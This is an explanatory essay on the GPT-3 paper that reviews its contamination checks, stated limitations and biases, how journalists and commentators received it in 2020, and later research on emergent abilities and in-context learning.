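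The new results also weaken the argument from the smaller model. On PIQA, Llama 1 models with as few as 7 billion parameters benefited about as much as the largest one, or more. GPT-3's smaller comparison model was about that size, so its similar drop could come from contamination or from the flagged examples being easier for every model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the rule with the largest effect can favour rules that pick out easy questions.

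*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3's 13-gram rule. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. The rule removed 6.09% of the matches they found for CodeForces and 0.10% of those for MBPP, both programming benchmarks. All the methods they tried, combined, removed only 10.87% and 0.57%. In a separate experiment, they mixed artificial duplicates into training data at a realistic rate, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 points even on questions that had no duplicate in the data.

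Developers still use word matching, and it catches mistakes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it standard practice in *INFINI-GRAM MINI* and found up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading benchmark, in web crawls. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 13-gram check found 175 of 450 logic questions in the training pool. The researchers had assumed the source of those questions was only for evaluation. Removing them changed individual results by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points.

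Some recent work goes further than OpenAI did in 2020. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers ran a check based on GPT-3's protocol, then deleted the matching training text and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. *IronLLM* (2026) combines 5-gram matching with a search for training examples that are similar in meaning. Outsiders can seldom run such checks because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, the training text is usually unavailable.

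### Other weaknesses the authors listed

Brown and colleagues also describe limits unrelated to leaked test data. GPT-3's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence, contradicted earlier passages or included sentences that did not follow. They noticed informally that it struggled with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?", despite its high PIQA score. They give no figures for this, but it is another reason not to treat that score as proof that GPT-3 understood everyday physics. They also list its near-chance results on ANLI and WiC, and the uncertainty over whether it learns tasks from the prompt or recognises them.

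The authors considered the training objective a more fundamental problem. The prediction loss gives every token equal weight, whether it is "the" or the name or number that the sentence is about. They also suggested that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, may need to take actions towards a goal as well as make predictions. And GPT-3 had learned only from text, with no video or physical interaction to connect its words to the world.

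GPT-3 needed few examples in a prompt, but "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" notes that it was trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, its 300 billion training tokens would take a person about 1,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes models the size of GPT-3 as expensive and inconvenient to use, and suggests distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a large one on particular tasks. The paper estimates that generating 100 pages of text uses only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, so the difficulty was mainly the hardware needed to run 175 billion parameters.

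The authors also say that GPT-3's decisions are hard to interpret and that it is not necessarily well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. The authors point out that GPT-3's performance varied much more than people's across benchmarks. This is indirect evidence about calibration, because a model can do badly on a test and still assign suitably low probabilities to its answers.

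GPT-3 also reproduced biases in its training text. The authors gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the continuation. For 83% of the occupations, a male word was more likely. They summarised the bias as an average over occupations:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{jobs}}}\sum_{\text{jobs}} \log\frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{context})}$$

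An average of zero would mean no overall leaning toward male or female words. The average was −1.11 for the plain wording, −2.14 for openings such as "The competent detective was a", and −1.15 with "incompetent" instead. If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about 3 times as probable as female ones with the plain wording and 8.5 times as probable with "competent".

In another test, the authors had GPT-3 continue phrases such as "Christians are" and counted the words it used. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The authors describe their whole bias analysis as preliminary, and such word counts depend heavily on the prompts.

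### The remedies they proposed

Brown and colleagues predicted that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" because of the problems with the training objective and the lack of contact with the world. Self-supervised training takes the correct answers from the text itself, without human labels. The researchers proposed learning from people what the model should aim for, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful behaviour), and adding other kinds of data such as images.

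Developers have since adopted all three. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a 2022 successor to GPT-3, and its GPT-4 accepted images in 2023. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes reinforcement learning close to the goal-directed training the GPT-3 paper suggested. The largest model acts in settings such as a search engine or a simulated conversation with a user, a program scores the outcome, and training favours the behaviour that scored well.

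These methods add to next-token prediction but have not replaced it. Pre-training still takes most of the computing power in K2-Horizon, whose largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3.

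## How the result came to be read as general ability, and what later studies found

GPT-3 became widely known in July 2020, about seven weeks after the paper came out, when people with early access began posting its output on Twitter, including poems, working web-page code and imaginary interviews. Journalists wrote mainly about these examples. None of the three July articles described below gives a benchmark score.

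### What journalists wrote in 2020

The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020), published the day after the paper, wrongly put GPT-3 at ten times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of GPT-2. The paper's factor of ten is relative to the largest comparable model of any kind.

In an MIT Technology Review article dated 20 July, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, Will Douglas Heaven called GPT-3 "a big leap forward" and reported that it could produce short stories, guitar tabs and web-page layouts. But he attributed this to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". He also noted its absurd mistakes and its sexist and racist output, and compared its writing to a scrapbook of text from the internet.

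Two days later Tom Simonite, in Wired's *Did a Person Write This Headline?*, asked whether GPT-3 was a "quantum leap in artificial intelligence". He found the text fluent but often false or contradictory, and noted that people tweet a system's best results more often than its failures. He also quoted Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who said GPT-3 had no internal model of the world and so could not do reasoning that requires one.

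Farhad Manjoo's New York Times column of 29 July, reprinted in Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence*, was the most excited of the three. Manjoo called the software "amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying", and described its flexibility as "a key advance" because it needed little extra training for a new use. Manjoo also warned that GPT-3 probably mirrored society's biases and was bad at telling fact from fiction.

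None of these writers claimed that general intelligence had arrived. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, listed eight headlines from that summer and found the mainstream ones somewhat alarmist, but judged the articles generally less sensational than their titles. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted on 19 July that the hype was "way too much". He called GPT-3 impressive, but said it had serious weaknesses, sometimes made "very silly mistakes" and was "just a very early glimpse" of what AI would do.

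The examples themselves were probably more misleading than the articles. Dale describes how people ran the same prompt several times and kept the best result. The Guardian did something similar for an essay it presented as entirely written by a robot, when its editors had in fact assembled it from the best parts of eight outputs. If each output is good with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good output in $n$ attempts is

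$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Dale cites an estimate that GPT-2 needed about 100 attempts to produce a piece of fiction worth showing, and GPT-3 about five. At success rates of 1% and 20% per attempt, eight attempts would yield at least one good piece 8% of the time with GPT-2 and 83% of the time with GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but a reader who sees only the chosen piece can't tell that about four in five GPT-3 attempts weren't worth showing.

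### Who made the stronger claim

The reading of GPT-3 as a step towards general ability came more from investors, philosophers and online forums. A speaker on a podcast from the investment firm a16z took its two-digit arithmetic as a promising sign of progress towards general AI, arguing that one would not expect to find arithmetic in text. This was a weak example, because a model this large could have memorised most of the answers. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and the web contains many sums.

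*Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected nine short responses at the end of July. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence" because it could do many different things, including write programs and play chess and Go, though it played neither game very well. He added that human-level AI was probably still decades away. Amanda Askell, one of the GPT-3 paper's authors, was more restrained and wrote that "on most tasks GPT-3 is far from human level".

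Chalmers also mentioned that Mitchell had given GPT-3 letter puzzles, such as what "iijjkk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". He thought it did a reasonable job, though not as well as a program Mitchell had written specifically for such puzzles. Wired had reported that GPT-3 struggled with analogies in Mitchell's experiments, so the mixed results seem to have been open to either interpretation.

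Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, noticed that the paper was "fairly reserved" about general intelligence, and doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards it. They had a colleague give GPT-3 short scenes to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." When they rewrote the scene as a question about whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, GPT-3 answered "safe".

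They concluded that it could not be relied on, since nobody knows in advance which wording will work. That seems right, and it agrees with how much the paper's own scores depend on the prompt. They also concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", but a handful of examples is too few to show this. The correct answer to the rewritten question is also poor evidence of understanding, because a random guess between two options would be right half the time.

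Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti went further than Marcus and Davis and called the interpretation of GPT-3 as general AI "uninformed science fiction". They based this partly on their own three tests, which covered mathematics, meaning and ethics. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them, criticises these tests as significantly flawed.

### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI itself encouraged the idea that GPT-3 had a new ability. In an unsigned press statement for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it, and that "a new capability: 'few-shot' learning" had emerged from it.

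Demonstrations had helped models much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so few-shot learning did not first appear at that size. The paper's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT-2, with first showing that few-shot learning occurs in language models, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains. In their conclusion, Brown and colleagues describe "roughly predictable trends of scaling" and say only that very large models "may be an important ingredient" in adaptable, general language systems.

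The statement was more pessimistic than the paper about what would come next. It said that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that addressing GPT-3's weaknesses would require new ideas. The paper gave a narrower warning about the limits of training a model only to predict text.

### Two informed readings

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, drew the opposite conclusion about scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that began as a response to the paper in May 2020. Branwen thought the trend mattered more than the scores, and that critics who listed the benchmarks GPT-3 had failed were missing this. Many researchers had expected returns to diminish well before 175 billion parameters, and Branwen had suspected the same, but the loss kept falling about as predicted.

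GPT-3 also seemed to have room for improvement. OpenAI had used a simple design from 2018, trained it only on text, and tested it with prompts that Branwen considered bad. Training had cost roughly $5 million by Branwen's estimate and had taken only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Governments and large companies could afford a model 100 or 1,000 times bigger.

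Branwen also proposed a mechanism. A small network can lower its loss by memorising sums, but a large enough body of text contains too many to memorise. Past some point, the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn how to add. The same pressure, applied to thousands of small tasks that vary from one document to the next, would favour a general procedure for working out a task from examples.

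This argument was meant to justify building a larger model and seeing what happens, and it does that well. It is less convincing as a description of GPT-3, whose accuracy on addition fell sharply as the numbers got longer. Branwen wrote that the curves "still are not bending", whereas Brown and colleagues thought "a slight bending of the curve can perhaps be detected". A smooth trend in loss also does not show which abilities will improve or when, a question Branwen raised but did not answer.

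The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, read the paper within days and found it disappointing, mainly because it said little about learning from examples, despite its title. In the paper's graph of SuperGLUE scores against the number of demonstrations, the first demonstration helped and the rest added little. On many individual tests, including WiC, ANLI and most of the reading tests, few-shot scores had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters and were well below those of fine-tuned systems. Scores on others, such as BoolQ and CB, were too noisy to show a trend.

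nostalgebraist also found the arithmetic results hard to interpret. GPT-3 received 50 solved problems before each new one. If it had learned to add in pre-training, it should have needed one or two examples to recognise the task, and it is unclear what the fiftieth could tell it. If it was working out the rules from the examples, it had a general reasoning ability far more remarkable than anything the authors claimed. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed a way to find out, by testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetics" in which the symbols have new meanings. A general reasoner should do nearly as well on these as on real sums.

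The experiment that most impressed nostalgebraist was one the paper treats as minor. The authors defined an invented word, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used it correctly in a sentence. Linguists give children similar tests. But the paper gives only six such examples, the first answered by a human, and doesn't compare model sizes for this task.

The best reply came from a commenter called dxu, who argued that a flat curve could mean either that the model is unsuited to the task or that it is not yet large enough, in which case performance could rise suddenly at a larger size. dxu listed eight tests, including arithmetic, BoolQ, CB and the third round of ANLI, on which scores had been flat or noisy in small models and then improved quickly. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and answered that these jumps were indistinguishable from noise.

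Each was right about some of the tests. CB is too small a test for its jumps to mean much, but noise can't explain a rise from 8% to 80% on 2,000 addition problems, where the standard error is below one percentage point. dxu's general point also holds, because a flat curve can't rule out a later rise, although it can't predict one either. Much larger models did eventually beat chance on WiC.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including the view that calling few-shot learning "meta-learning" had caused confusion. But nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020", and admitted having wrongly assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts as a practical tool. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 for that purpose.

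### Were the jumps real?

dxu's comparison with a "phase change", as when water freezes, became a research topic. Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it. They listed three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in the GPT-3 family at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

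Strictly speaking, three-digit addition does not fit this definition. The model with 6.7 billion parameters got 0.9% right, or about 18 of 2,000 problems, while random guessing among the possible answers would get only one or two. So the ability was already present, to a very small degree, in a model half the size of the one at which it supposedly emerged.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo developed this kind of objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting a whole answer of $L$ digits right is

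$$P(\text{whole answer}) = p^L$$

For a five-digit answer, steady progress on single digits becomes a much more abrupt rise in correct answers:

| Correct digits | Correct five-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Accuracy measured by exact match rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to reach the right answer, scores improved much more smoothly. For multiple-choice tests, they replaced accuracy with a score based on the probability the model gave each option, and again found smoother improvement.

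Applying the formula backwards to the paper's three-digit additions suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. If the answers are three digits long, the three largest models' exact-match scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% correspond to about 21%, 44% and 93% of digits correct, and the smallest model's 0.2% corresponds to about 13%. The last jump is much less extreme by this measure, but accuracy still rises slowly through the first six models and quickly after that. The calculation is rough because a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once.

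Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that on six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, the loss on the correct answers had already been improving in small models. They did not think this fully explained emergence, because it doesn't explain why the jump comes at a particular size.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all. Part of their evidence is that training runs differing only in their random starting values can split into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that doesn't. The average over many runs then looks gradual even though individual runs do not. They also argue that a sudden curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that the most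 convincing sign is a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. Nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued for such a mechanism.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-3 than they appear to. People doing arithmetic need every digit to be right, so the jump in correct answers was real and useful. Schaeffer and colleagues cast doubt on the inference that something equally abrupt happened inside the model, or that the jump was impossible to predict.

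Some of the confusion also comes from the word "emergent". Berti and colleagues describe a looser use, which they call a tacit consensus in the media, in which it covers any ability a model picks up from predicting text without being trained for it specifically. The NeurIPS statement makes sense on that reading. But GPT-2's abilities were also emergent in this sense, and such abilities need not appear suddenly.

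### Learning or recognition

The paper left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its demonstrations or recognises one it already knows. Later researchers tested this by giving models demonstrations with wrong answers, a test similar to nostalgebraist's fake arithmetic.

Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 model set-ups, some of them with GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations, normally 16 per prompt, with random ones, so that a favourable film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, much less than would be expected if the models were learning the task from how the questions and answers were paired. The demonstrations still helped, mainly by showing which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and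 how to lay out the response.

This is strong evidence that, on familiar tasks such as judging sentiment, models like GPT-3 used demonstrations largely to recognise the task. It does not show that the models were unable to learn from demonstrations, because random labels gave them no consistent new rule to learn. With two possible labels, for example, a random one is right half the time. The result also provides little evidence about unscrambling words or arithmetic, where the answer is not chosen from a short list.

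Jerry Wei and colleagues ran a harder test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They flipped every label in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", then scored the models against the true labels. A model that ignored the demonstrations would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50%. Small models' accuracy changed little. The accuracy of code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from about 90% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed answer more than three-quarters of the time.

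Recognising a familiar task can't explain that, because the model had to override what it had learned about positive and negative reviews. But it could still judge the sentiment as usual and swap the answer, so it did not have to learn a skill from nothing. This puts the result somewhere in the middle of the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described. The result is also only indirect evidence about the GPT-3 of 2020, because code-davinci-002 was a later model with extensive training on code.

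Jane Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the two processes separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using models that included GPT-3 models. They used random labels to isolate recognition, and arbitrary symbols, which a model could understand only from the pairs, to isolate learning. Recognition improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, but learning improved with both. This supports the GPT-3 paper's suggestion that larger models make better use of their demonstrations, at least for sorting texts into categories.

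Askell had encountered the same problem in 2020, when she gave GPT-3 a puzzle in a language she had invented and its first answer followed the rule. She asked whether it was generalising or combining things it had already seen, and had begun to doubt that the two could be cleanly separated. The label experiments partly support her doubt, since a model that reverses its judgement of a film review is both generalising and combining things it has already seen.

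### What later progress can and cannot settle

The systems of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3, and the debate about general intelligence is now about them. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, reports on a Nature commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chalmers was right when he said in 2020 that GPT-3 itself mattered less than where it was going.

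OpenAI's remark that scaling was probably nearing its limits looks wrong, since developers later got much better results from models trained with far more computation. Branwen's forecast was more accurate. But developers also adopted the remedies Brown and colleagues proposed, so the gains can't be attributed to size alone. nostalgebraist's prediction that any route to general AI through such models would need something more effective than few-shot prompts, such as fine-tuning, has also held up.

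Progress since then is much weaker evidence about GPT-3 itself. A later model's success at long addition shows that the approach could produce better results, but GPT-3 got about three-quarters of its four-digit sums wrong.
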